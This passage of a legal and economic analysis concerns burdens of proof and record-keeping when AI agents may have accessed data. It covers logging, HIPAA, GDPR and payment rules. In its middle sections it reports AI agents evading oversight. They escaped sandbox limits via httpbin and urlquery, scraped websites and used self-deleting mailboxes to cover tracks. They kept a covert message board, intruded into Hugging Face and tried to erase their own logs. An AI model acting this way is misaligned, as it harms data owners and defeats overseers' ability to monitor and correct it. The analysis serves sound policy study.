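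The court's point about uncertainty is a serious problem for valuing evidential damage. The $176 depends on knowing that the agent opened 150 of the 850 files, and the worse a deployer's records are, the harder it is to estimate how many files were opened. Shifting the burden of persuasion avoids the calculation. Israeli courts have shifted the burden in cases where a hospital's missing records left a patient unable to prove negligence.

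Porat and Stein's proposal also requires a wrongful act. A deployer that never logged anything has not taken evidence away unless it had a duty to keep logs. Wage law and German medical law both impose a duty to keep records, and their rules for missing records build on that duty. For most agents, no comparable duty exists yet.

### Zero retention and short-lived logs

Even without a duty to keep records, someone decides what an agent's log will contain. A model essay published by ComplexDiscovery lists some of the choices: whether to keep records for 30 days or 400, whether to log every request or one in 100, and whether to note which version of the model answered. The essay calls such a log the first draft of its operator's defence. In the written interrogation that follows, a tutor accepts that these choices determine which questions can be answered from the log, but not that companies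 make them to defend themselves. Engineers usually make them for more ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed.

A missing record affects a customer the same way whether it was lost or never made. If the log records one request in 100, finding no entry for her file lowers the chance that the agent opened it only from 30% to 29.8%. Rule 37(e) gives her no remedy, because it covers lost records and nobody recorded the other 99 requests.

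Some providers also offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store prompts or answers after responding. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told customers with these contracts that the order did not affect them because it had no logs of theirs to keep.

Deployers have good reasons to sign zero-retention contracts. A hospital may not want copies of its patients' details on a provider's servers, and European data protection law prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A rule that treated every such contract as a cover-up would punish deployers for protecting the people the rule was meant to help.

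A deployer can keep its own records even if the model provider retains none. It sends the prompts, receives the answers and usually carries out the tool calls, so it can log all of them. It may not be able to save the model's full written reasoning, because some providers don't pass it on, but it doesn't need that to establish limits on what the agent could have done. A list of which credential was used to open which record is more useful for that and contains much less private information than a transcript.

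Keeping logs only briefly is harder to defend when incidents are discovered late. If Services Australia had deleted its server logs after 30 days, it would have lost the relevant ones long before OpenAI's email gave it a reason to keep them. A deployer with the same policy could also say it had no reason to keep its logs, if it had not noticed the incident either. The duty to preserve records depends on what a party can foresee, so the duty may begin later for a company that pays little attention to its agents than for one that watches them closely.

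Losey (2026), a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, warns in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that a company that waits for a lawsuit may find that its best source of evidence was a system "whose memory expired on schedule". Losey asks how long courts will tolerate this. Under Rule 37(e), courts may have little choice if the memory expired before anyone could foresee a dispute.

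### The accounts and the expiring mailbox

Sometimes an agent leaves part of the record with an outside service. In late September 2026, investigators at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours using only public data to trace what OpenAI's agents had done on government and other websites since March. Smalley (2026) reports 55 targeted sites in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

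*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) explains how the agents combined two public services to get around the limits of their sandbox. They wrote a small program and put it into a link that httpbin, a testing tool for developers, would turn into a web page. Then they had urlquery, a service that scans suspicious links, open the page in its own browser. The program fetched data from the target website and copied it into something urlquery recorded, such as the page title. The agents then read the data in urlquery's scan report.

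Those scan reports are public, so they accidentally became a log of the agents' activity that anyone could read. The investigators found that agents had reached a pre-production system of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though as far as they know the data there was public. They also found an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return extra rows, but could not confirm that it had worked.

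The agents also left gaps in the record. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) describes how the agents used private accounts with a website analysis service, which concealed their searches, and temporary mailboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Majid and colleagues concluded that some records were "erased or inaccessible", so they could not use public information alone to rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

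Erased and inaccessible records need different remedies. The service may still have the searches that agents made through private accounts, and OpenAI may have those agents' transcripts. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data. If an agent read a message in the expired mailbox, its transcript should contain the text. A court would not treat that message as lost under Rule 37(e), because it could be replaced through discovery. A message that arrived after the agent stopped checking may be gone.

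The public cannot tell which of these gaps OpenAI can fill. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research, which is plausible but does not account for the rest.

### The message board that OpenAI cleared

Deployers can also remove evidence while repairing damage an agent has caused. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, as a message board where they shared notes and ways of reaching the internet. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this "had the side effect of clearing the message board".

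The rebuild removed the board from the live system, along with its record of what the agents had told one another in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI states in its technical report that when it took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it "preserved its storage". If the saved copy is complete, the rebuild did not destroy the evidence. The agents had a new board by 8 July, which is the one METR's investigators later studied.

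If OpenAI had not saved the storage, Rule 37(e) would probably not have applied, because on 5 July the company had little reason to expect a lawsuit over what looked like an internal problem. But in late May a team had seen an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June also identified the board. The leaders handling the July incident did not grasp its significance. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counted as the company's.

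By 20 July, OpenAI had connected its agents to a break-in at another company. It then used a controlled process to preserve the files held in the agents' outside storage account before removing them. It also reimaged compromised machines, overwriting them with a clean copy of their software. Reimaging is sound security practice, but it destroys any evidence on the machines that hasn't been copied.

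Hugging Face had the same problem in its own rebuild. A rule that punished every loss of evidence would give both companies a reason to leave a compromised machine running. "Reasonable steps" is a better test here, because a court can ask whether there was time to make a copy.

### When the agent erases the record

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their own activity logs during internal tests. If a model did succeed, should a court treat the deployer as having destroyed the evidence?

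Under Rule 37(e), an adverse inference depends on a party's intent to keep information out of a lawsuit. An agent is not a party, and its reasons for altering or deleting records may have nothing to do with litigation. METR found that in July, agents studied how to edit or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check them for cheating.

A deployer should not escape responsibility by describing its agent as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which ComplexDiscovery's tutorial includes, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as a separate legal entity. But holding a company responsible for what its software did does not mean finding that the company intended it.

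If an agent chooses which entries to delete, the deletion is evidence about what they contained, just as it would be if an employee had done it. A court can take this into account even if no one at the company was at fault. The expiring mailbox is much weaker evidence, because temporary mail services often delete everything on a timer. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had meant to cover their tracks, although Smalley quotes its co-founder Pippa Thompson as calling it "possible".

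Blame should depend mainly on whether the deployer left the log where the agent could change it. Storing logs where an agent cannot alter them is an ordinary precaution, and after the summer of 2026 deployers cannot easily claim they had no warning. If an agent deletes a log it should not have had access to, it seems fair to treat the loss as the deployer's carelessness, or as something worse if the deployer had seen earlier attempts and done nothing.

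Under Rule 37(e), even a finding of carelessness might not help the customer. If an agent erased its log, it would usually do so during the run, before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit and so before the duty to preserve began. If the deployer had the burden of proof, the cause of the gap would not matter. But a deployer whose logs burned in a data-centre fire would then also fail to meet that burden, unless it could show without those logs that there was a limit on what the agent could have done.

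Records on outside services are harder to preserve. A deployer cannot stop a mail company from deleting a mailbox, but it can decide whether its agent can open one. If the network had blocked the agents from every mail service, OpenAI would not have needed the missing messages to show that they had sent nothing by email.

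## Existing rules that make the holder of data or money exclude harm

Some organisations already have to disprove harm, or prove that they took proper care to prevent it. An American hospital that discovers improper access to a patient's record has to treat the record as compromised unless it can show that compromise is unlikely. In Europe, a company sued over stolen personal data has to prove that its security was adequate. Banks in both America and Europe have to prove that a customer authorised a payment she denies making.

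### Health records in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers American health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient data for them. The breach rules are in the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. They apply once someone has acquired, accessed, used or disclosed patient information in a way the privacy rules don't permit. The law then presumes a breach unless the organisation demonstrates "a low probability" that the information has been compromised. To do so, it has to assess at least four factors:

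- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since

An organisation that can't rebut the presumption must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It must also inform the health secretary, and the local media if the breach involves more than 500 residents of a state. HIPAA does not let patients sue for compensation.

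The 60 days start when the organisation learns of the breach or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence, so failing to look does not delay the deadline. By contrast, the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit may start later for a company that pays little attention.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2010), an incident was a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. A hospital that didn't know what had happened could therefore more easily decide it had nothing to report. The 2013 amendment made that uncertainty count against the hospital.

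Reversing the burden of proof at the ordinary civil standard would not help the customer who faces an 18% chance that an agent opened her file, because the company could still show that the agent probably didn't open it. HIPAA avoids this problem with a stricter standard, under which the holder must show a low probability that the data was compromised. The regulation doesn't define "low" with a number, but 18% would be hard to call low, while the 0.6% from a tested limit would be easy to defend.

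Such a strict standard is reasonable partly because an organisation that fails to meet it only has to send notices. Suppose leaving a patient unaware of a real breach is 19 times as bad as sending her an unnecessary letter. The earlier formula, 1 / (1 + k), then sets the threshold for notifying her at a 5% chance of a breach, but few people would want a court to award full compensation on a chance that low.

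The presumption also applies only if there was an impermissible use or disclosure. If nobody can tell whether an agent opened any patient's record, the hospital can argue that the presumption doesn't apply. HIPAA's definition of disclosure includes giving outsiders access to information, so a hospital that left records on a public website would probably lose that argument. The hospital would have a stronger argument if its own agent held a credential but may never have used it.

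### What the ransomware guidance relies on

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. In July 2016, the American Hospital Association (2016) told its members about *Ransomware and HIPAA*, new guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services. Under the guidance, encrypting patient data with ransomware counts as acquiring it, because the attackers have "taken possession or control of the information". The presumption of a breach therefore applies even if a hospital has no sign that anyone read the files.

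To rebut it, the guidance recommends identifying the exact strain of malware and working out what it is programmed to do. This can help establish what data the malware looks for, whether it tries to send data out, whether it spreads and whether it leaves hidden software behind. If the strain contains no code for sending files, the hospital has a good argument that the malware sent none.

An AI agent has no comparable list of programmed steps. A hospital that knew an intruder ran on GPT-5.6 Sol could infer something about its abilities, but not what it did during the intrusion. For that, the hospital would have to rely on its logs and on whatever limits its systems had enforced.

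Properly encrypted data falls outside the notification rule, but only while it stays encrypted. A hospital that loses an encrypted laptop while it is switched off need not notify anyone. If a user has logged in and then clicked on a malicious link, however, HHS says the presumption applies, because the disk now decrypts files for the malware just as it does for the user. An agent with a working credential is in the same position as the malware, since the system decrypts data for it too.

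### The health test applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

Suppose the five Hugging Face datasets that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026 had contained patient records, and that HIPAA had applied to Hugging Face.

The presumption would apply to Hugging Face, whose own investigation found impermissible access to each of the five datasets. HIPAA excuses some honest mistakes by people acting under an organisation's authority, but the agents had no authority from Hugging Face. It also excuses a disclosure if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information. Hugging Face could hardly claim that, since the agents had stored files on outside accounts.

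It would then go through the four factors. Names and diagnoses would count heavily against it on the first factor. Its position on the second would have improved by 21 July, because by then it knew that the agents were OpenAI's and had been looking for help with a test. Those facts make identity theft or blackmail less likely.

The third factor would count against Hugging Face, because the agents had read the content. For the fourth factor, OpenAI could promise to delete any copies, but Hugging Face would need evidence that none remained in the outside accounts and computing environment the agents had used.

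Hugging Face would probably have to notify the patients in all five datasets. The agents were in its systems until 13 July, and its security software had registered them. If a diligent company would have understood those signals by 13 July, the deadline would be 11 September at the latest.

A sixth dataset is a harder case because the agents could have opened it but left no trace of doing so. A regulator might apply the reasoning about ransomware and argue that agents in control of a machine controlled everything on it. The presumption would then cover whatever the agents could reach, which is close to the deployer-burden rule. Hugging Face could reply that ransomware leaves evidence in every file it encrypts, whereas merely being able to open a dataset leaves none. Hugging Face's reading of the regulation is probably better, so patients in the sixth dataset would not be notified.

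### Proving that security was good enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Articles 24 and 32 require them to have security appropriate to the risk, and Article 5(2) requires them to be able to show that they follow the regulation's principles, which include security. People who suffer damage from an infringement can claim compensation under Article 82, but under Article 82(3) a controller owes nothing if it can prove that it bears no responsibility at all for what caused the damage.

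*Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, concerned a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that attackers had got into the agency's systems and that personal data taken from those systems was on the internet. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman sought 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia rejected her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

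The EU court held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. If claimants had to prove that it wasn't, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. The agency couldn't escape liability just because outside criminals had carried out the attack.

But the court did not treat the break-in as proof of bad security, because the GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not to eliminate every one. National judges have to examine which security measures the controller took, how it applied them and how well they worked. They don't always need an expert's report, and if they have one, they can't simply adopt its conclusion.

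Under this burden, a controller can defeat the claim by proving that its security was appropriate, even if everyone agrees that criminals stole the data. Under a similar rule for agents, OpenAI could have argued that its containment in July was reasonable even though it failed. Its earlier alerts would have weakened that argument, but a court would have considered it. The argument would not have helped under a strict deployer-burden rule, because OpenAI would have had to prove that its agents could not escape, and they did.

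The claimant still has to show that she suffered damage, and the infringement must have caused it. Fear of future misuse can count as damage, however small the harm, but the national court has to check that the fear is well founded in her circumstances. A customer who doesn't know whether an agent opened her file has less evidence than the Bulgarian claimant, who could point to data on the internet.

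In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop mistakenly gave one customer's paperwork to another and got it back within about half an hour. The same court held that the first customer's fear that the second might have copied the papers was not damage if it was proven that the second never learned what they contained. The ruling does not settle what should happen when nobody can establish whether an agent read a file.

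The GDPR is most useful when a company's agent searches the company's own customer files. The company is the controller, and it would have trouble blaming an outsider for what its own software did. In the earlier example, it would have to explain why an agent answering one billing question needed a credential that gave access to 40,000 records.

### Payments the customer denies making

Since 1978, the U.S. Electronic Fund Transfer Act has required a bank that wants to hold a customer liable for a disputed transfer to prove that she authorised it (U.S. Code section 1693g, *Consumer liability*). If she did not authorise it, the bank has to prove that it met the conditions for charging her anything.

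The cardholder's share of the loss is normally at most $50. It can rise to $500 if she learns that her card is missing and takes more than two business days to report it, but only for losses that the bank shows a prompt report would have prevented. She can lose more if she ignores an unauthorised transfer on her statement for over 60 days. The section doesn't specify a standard of proof, so courts presumably apply the ordinary civil one.

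The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2, has similar rules. When a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment (for example, by checking a PIN), that it recorded the payment accurately and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the customer's card or banking app will "not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The bank must also provide supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence.

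As soon as a customer disputes a payment, a European bank has to show that its system worked. This is almost the reverse of the presumption in English law that computers work.

PSD2 also determines who has to sue, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

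On 15 October 2026, the court ruled that a bank in this position has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day. To recover the money from her afterwards, the bank has to prove that she was grossly negligent. It may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The quick refund may help her more than the burden of proof does, since many people would give up before suing a bank for €700.

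When a separate company starts the payment on the customer's behalf, the customer's bank still refunds her first, then recovers the money from that company if it was responsible. The company has to prove that its own part of the process worked. Under a similar arrangement for AI agents, a patient would not have to find out whether the hospital or the model provider was to blame before being paid.

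### The new EU rules and payments by agents

The EU is about to replace these payment rules. A European Parliament committee approved the new regulation on 1 December 2026, and a final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*), so PSD2 will govern disputes until at least autumn 2028.

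The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the burden of proving authorisation on the payment company. The agreed regulation extends refunds to some payments that the customer made herself because a fraudster impersonated her bank. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The Portugal Brief quotes a sensible rule that the bank can demand nothing from her "beyond what such a consumer can reasonably be expected to have". People affected by AI agents could benefit from the same protection.

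Neither the 1978 Act nor PSD2 contains rules written for AI agents. Suppose a woman starts a shopping agent and gives it her card, which makes her the deployer. She asks for a €90 helmet, and the agent buys a €900 bicycle. The bank can prove that the card details were correct, but the evidence of what she asked for is in the agent's transcript, which the bank doesn't have.

In the United States, the bank would probably say that she authorised the purchase. The Act's definition of an unauthorised transfer generally excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave her card or code, until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear whether software can be such a person. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. The result could depend on whether she had agreed to each purchase or to anything the agent chose.

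A spending limit would avoid much of this argument. If the card had been limited to €100, the agent could not have used it to buy the bicycle. The new regulation will let customers set a maximum per payment or per period. By default, an increase in the limit will take effect only after four hours. This delay is meant to stop fraudsters, but it could also give someone time to notice an agent asking for more money.

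The regulation also includes a requirement close to a bound. The compromise text from the Council of the European Union requires companies that read customers' bank accounts for them to have effective mechanisms that prevent access to any account the customer didn't choose. If such a company has to use the bank's ordinary customer interface, it must also log the data it accesses and normally delete the logs after three years. A company offering an agent that manages people's money might well come under these rules.

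### The rules side by side

| | US health data | GDPR | US payments | EU payments under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Impermissible use or disclosure of patient data | Claim for damage from an infringement, such as inadequate security | Dispute over the customer's liability for a transfer | Customer denies authorising a payment |
| What the organisation must show | The data was probably not compromised | Its security was appropriate, or it was in no way responsible | The customer authorised the transfer, or the conditions for charging her are met | The payment was authenticated and correctly processed, with further evidence if it alleges fraud or gross negligence |
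| Standard | "Low probability" of compromise | Left to national law | Not specified in the section | Not specified, but recorded use may not be enough |
| Result of failure | Notices to patients, the government and sometimes the media | Compensation, if the claimant proves her damage | The bank bears the loss, apart from a capped share | The bank bears the loss, apart from up to €50 in some cases |
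| What the affected person must do | Nothing | Prove damage linked to the infringement | Report the problem promptly | Report the payment promptly, and within 13 months |

The organisations in the table are all custodians of something definite, such as medical records or bank balances, which they hold for people they can usually identify. For each patient, a hospital can ask whether an intruder could have opened that person's records. A bank that fails to prove that a €700 payment was authorised loses about €700.

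When someone fears that strangers have her data, her losses are harder to count, and the law requires the most from her. HIPAA requires the organisation only to notify her, and the GDPR makes her prove her damage. None of these rules requires an organisation to pay full compensation for every harm it can't exclude.

### Harm to strangers

A hospital whose booking agent searches the hospital's own records is also a custodian, so the existing rules fit it fairly well. They fit OpenAI's situation in July much less well, because Hugging Face's users had not entrusted their datasets to OpenAI. OpenAI had no list of those users and no way to know in advance how much they could lose. Someone whose agent gets onto the open internet could harm almost anyone with a connected system.

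Custodian rules can put the burden of proof on the agent's victim. If an AI company's agent broke into an American hospital, HIPAA would require the hospital to show that patient records were probably safe. A European hospital would have to prove that its security had been appropriate. The AI company's transcripts would hold the best evidence of what the agent did, but neither set of rules gives the hospital a right to see them.

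HIPAA deals with a similar problem between a hospital and its contractors. A billing company that discovers a breach has to notify the hospital within 60 days and, as far as possible, identify every patient affected. But this duty depends on their business relationship, so it doesn't cover an AI company whose agent breaks in, because that company is not the hospital's contractor. The hospital might have to send thousands of notices because the AI company was slow to share what it knew.

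A deployer can't list everyone its agent might harm if the agent can reach the whole internet. If network controls limit the agent to six outside systems, and those controls hold, the deployer can at least notify the six owners, who have the customer lists the deployer lacks.

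## How the burden changes spending: the theory

A bank that will have to prove who authorised a payment can build its systems to record who did. The deployer of an AI agent can prepare in the same way, because it chooses the agent's permissions and decides what to log before anyone complains. It has a reason to keep records if it would lose a case without them, but if it would win without them, a log is mostly a risk to it. The burden of proof can therefore change what a deployer spends even if nobody ever sues.

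Economists have modelled how the burden of proof changes spending for decades without agreeing on who should have the burden. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about the evidence, especially whether it exists and whether both sides can get it.

### Giving the burden to the side with cheaper evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which side should have the burden of production if the aim is to make lawsuits as cheap as possible. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and either can pay to present it. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, since otherwise it would pay to present it and still lose. The other side never presents anything, because doing so could not improve its result.

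If the claimant has the burden, the expected cost is the chance that the agent opened her file multiplied by her cost of proving it. If the deployer has the burden, the expected cost is the chance that the agent didn't open the file multiplied by the deployer's cost of proving that. The court should put the burden on the side with the lower expected cost. For the customer with an 18% chance (150 in 850) that the agent opened her file, the deployer should have the burden only if producing the evidence would cost her more than about 4.7 times what it would cost the deployer.

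Hay and Spier's cost of discovery includes the time a claimant spends searching files that the defendant already knows are useless. A deployer may be able to list its agent's permissions in an afternoon, while the claimant's expert could need weeks to work them out.

Their model also explains why claimants usually have the burden. Suppose 90% of people obey the law and a claimant's evidence costs 50% more than the defendant's. The court should still leave the burden with the claimant unless the facts it already knows are at least six times as likely after a breach as after lawful conduct. Proof that an agent went through unrelated files might meet that threshold, but a customer's suspicion alone would not.

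Moving the burden of proof to the defendant can attract weak claims. A defendant will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence, so Hay and Spier expect some people with no real claim to sue, hoping for a settlement. This could be expensive for a company with 40,000 customers. Giving the agent a credential limited to one customer's account would help, because the same evidence could rebut claims from the other 39,999.

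### Why the burden might not affect care at all

Hay and Spier also show that, under their assumptions, the burden doesn't change whether a defendant takes care. Suppose precautions cost $10,000 and reduce the chance of a $1m accident from 5% to 1%, and presenting the evidence costs either side $20,000. If the claimant has the burden, a careless deployer expects to pay $50,000 in damages, while a careful one pays only the $10,000 for precautions. If the deployer has the burden, a careful one also expects to spend $200 proving its care (a 1% chance of spending $20,000), but its total of $10,200 is still less than $50,000, so it takes care either way.

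*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) goes further and finds that a lawsuit about someone's conduct affects that conduct most when the other side has the burden of proof. The $200 suggests one reason, since a deployer that has to pay to prove its care gains slightly less from being careful. Sanchirico points out that existing law mostly fits this finding, since claimants have to prove that defendants were negligent, and defendants usually have to prove any negligence by claimants.

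This is a serious objection to a deployer-burden rule, but it is much weaker if the claimant can't get the evidence. The careless deployer in the example expects to pay $50,000 only because the claimant can prove what the deployer did. If the deployer can avoid paying by keeping no records, it has no reason to spend $10,000 on precautions.

### When everyone knows that the deployer has the facts

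A party will sometimes disclose what it knows even when it has no legal duty to do so. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) traces this result, known as unravelling, to work published around 1980 by several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose a court knows that a deployer has a complete log of how many files its agent opened, and that the number is equally likely to be 0, 100, 200 or 300. The deployer can show the log or stay silent, but it can't forge one. If the court charged silent deployers for the average, 150 files, those with 0 or 100 would show their logs. The court would then charge silent deployers for 250 files, the average of 200 and 300, so those with 200 would show their logs too. Only deployers with 300 would have nothing to gain by showing theirs, so the court could assume that a silent deployer's agent had opened 300 files.

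*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) applies this reasoning to decision-makers who depend on people with something to gain. A sceptical judge can reach the right decision from one side's evidence if she knows what kinds of facts that side must have. Even a credulous judge can do so if the two sides want opposite results and both have the facts. The customer and the deployer want opposite results, but the customer doesn't have the facts.

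The reasoning also depends on the judge or jury treating silence as the worst case. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found in experiments that people aren't suspicious enough when someone withholds information. A legislature that wants courts to treat silence this way might therefore do better to create a legal presumption than to leave the inference to a jury.

### When the deployer may have no records

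Unravelling depends on the court knowing that the log exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers might keep quiet, and later economists have built on his idea that silence may mean the manager has nothing to disclose.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the deployer in the last example kept no log, and the court can't tell whether it did. A deployer whose log shows 0 or 100 files still produces the log. A deployer whose log shows 200 or 300 stays silent and hopes the court will think it has no log. The average for all silent deployers, with and without logs, is about 183 files. If the court charges each of them for 183 files, a deployer whose agent opened 300 escapes paying for 117. A deployer that really has no log pays for 183, although the average for deployers without logs is 150.

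The deployer has little reason to clear up the confusion, and it may not be able to. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme in this research: full disclosure breaks down when nobody is sure how much evidence a party has and the party can't prove that it has none. The risk of revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses also discourages disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that parties disclose less as such obstacles grow.

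A law that requires companies to disclose what they know can give them a reason to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. Under mandatory disclosure it has to publish the bad result too, so finding out is worth less and fewer firms do it. Customers learn more of what firms know, but firms know less, so either rule can be better overall.

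*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) assumes that tests are free and reaches a starker result. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested, so the seller tests and discloses. But buyers can presume that a seller who stays silent under mandatory disclosure has no results, which makes not having tested a credible excuse.

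A right to see a deployer's logs, without a duty on the deployer to keep them, could have the same effect. The deployer-burden rule avoids this because a deployer without a log can't rule out harm and therefore loses. Under this rule, the court no longer has to guess whether a log exists.

Polinsky and Shavell also find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Customers don't need to know the risk if the firm will always compensate them. Strict liability doesn't help someone who can't show that an agent touched her data, because she still has to prove some harm to claim compensation.

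Control over evidence can affect which permissions a deployer grants as well as which logs it keeps. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) describes a manager who can choose a safe project worth 4 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The risky project is worth less on average. An observer can't see which project the manager chose. The manager sometimes has proof of the outcome and can decide whether to show it. If the observer expects the safe project, the manager does better by choosing the risky one, then revealing a 6 or hiding a 0.

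A deployer that can hide bad runs has a similar reason to give its agent broad permissions. If an opponent is more likely than the manager to have the evidence, the manager becomes too cautious. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the manager chooses efficiently only when both sides are equally likely to have it.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployer's agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident this year by going outside its instructions. The agent could do $10m of harm, or $1m if the deployer spends $0.3m on containment. Each incident does either all the harm the agent could have done or none. A complete log costs $0.2m. Without one, the deployer can't prove that an incident did no harm, and a claimant can't prove that it did. If the deployer keeps a log, the claimant can get access to it.

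If the claimant has the burden, a deployer with no log never pays damages. When half of all incidents do harm, keeping a log would cost the deployer $0.2m plus an expected $0.5m in damages. Containment would cost it $0.3m and save it nothing. The deployer therefore buys neither, and other people bear the expected harm of $0.5m.

Now suppose the deployer has the burden, so it pays for all the harm its agent could have done unless its log shows that the agent did none. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars. The cost to society is the harm plus the deployer's spending. It excludes damages because they only move money between parties.

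| What the deployer buys | Deployer's cost if half of incidents do harm | Society's cost if half do harm | Deployer's cost if a tenth do harm | Society's cost if a tenth do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Logging | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Containment | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When half of incidents do harm, the deployer chooses containment, which is also the cheapest option for society. When only a tenth do, the deployer buys a log for $0.2m and expects to pay another $0.1m in damages. Society would be better off if the deployer spent nothing, since the expected harm is only $0.1m and the log prevents none of it.

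The two cases differ because the deployer pays for the harm its agent could have done, while society loses only the harm the agent did. Without a log, an incident costs the deployer $10m whether or not it does harm, so the deployer's expected cost is $1m in both cases. Containment saves the deployer $0.9m. It saves society $0.9m multiplied by the share of incidents that do harm, which is more than its $0.3m price only if over a third of incidents do harm.

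When the deployer bears the burden of proof and fewer than a fifth of incidents do harm, it buys a log to prove its innocence. If between a fifth and a third do harm, it buys containment that isn't worth its cost to society. Above a third, containment is worth its cost, and the deployer still buys it. When the claimant bears the burden, the deployer buys neither, which is best for society only if fewer than a third of incidents do harm.

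At these prices, putting the burden on the deployer wastes at most $0.2m, the price of the log, while leaving it on the claimant can waste up to $0.6m if every incident does harm and the deployer hasn't contained its agent. Other prices would change this comparison, so it isn't a general argument for putting the burden on the deployer.

A strict version of the rule would accept only proof that the agent could not have done harm. A log showing that the agent did no harm would then be worthless to the deployer, who would choose containment in both cases. When a tenth of incidents do harm, containment would cost society slightly more than the log.

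A court could remove the distortion by charging deployers without records for the average harm instead. It would charge $5m for each uncontained incident if half do harm, or $1m if a tenth do. The deployer's costs would then match society's, and it would choose containment in the first case and nothing in the second. But the court would need to know how often incidents do harm, which is hard to learn if deployers keep no logs.

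### Lawsuits and useful agents

The example leaves out the cost of going to court. Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, treat a presumption as something a court can make stronger or weaker. A strong presumption for defendants prevents lawsuits altogether but encourages people to neglect their duties. A strong one for claimants does the opposite. A presumption between these extremes leads to some neglect and some litigation, and the best one balances their costs.

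In the example, nobody sues over an incident without a log if the claimant has the burden, but every incident might lead to a lawsuit if the deployer has it. Containment saves society $0.15m compared with buying nothing. If half of incidents do harm, legal costs of more than $1.5m per incident would outweigh the benefit of moving the burden.

A deployer can also decide not to run the agent. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* weighs this loss of useful activity against the benefit of deterrence. Suppose an agent is worth $0.25m a year to its deployer, and a tenth of incidents do harm. Running it without a log or containment would leave society $0.15m better off. But if the deployer bears the burden of proof, the cheapest way to run the agent costs $0.3m, which is more than the agent is worth to the deployer, so it gives up a useful agent.

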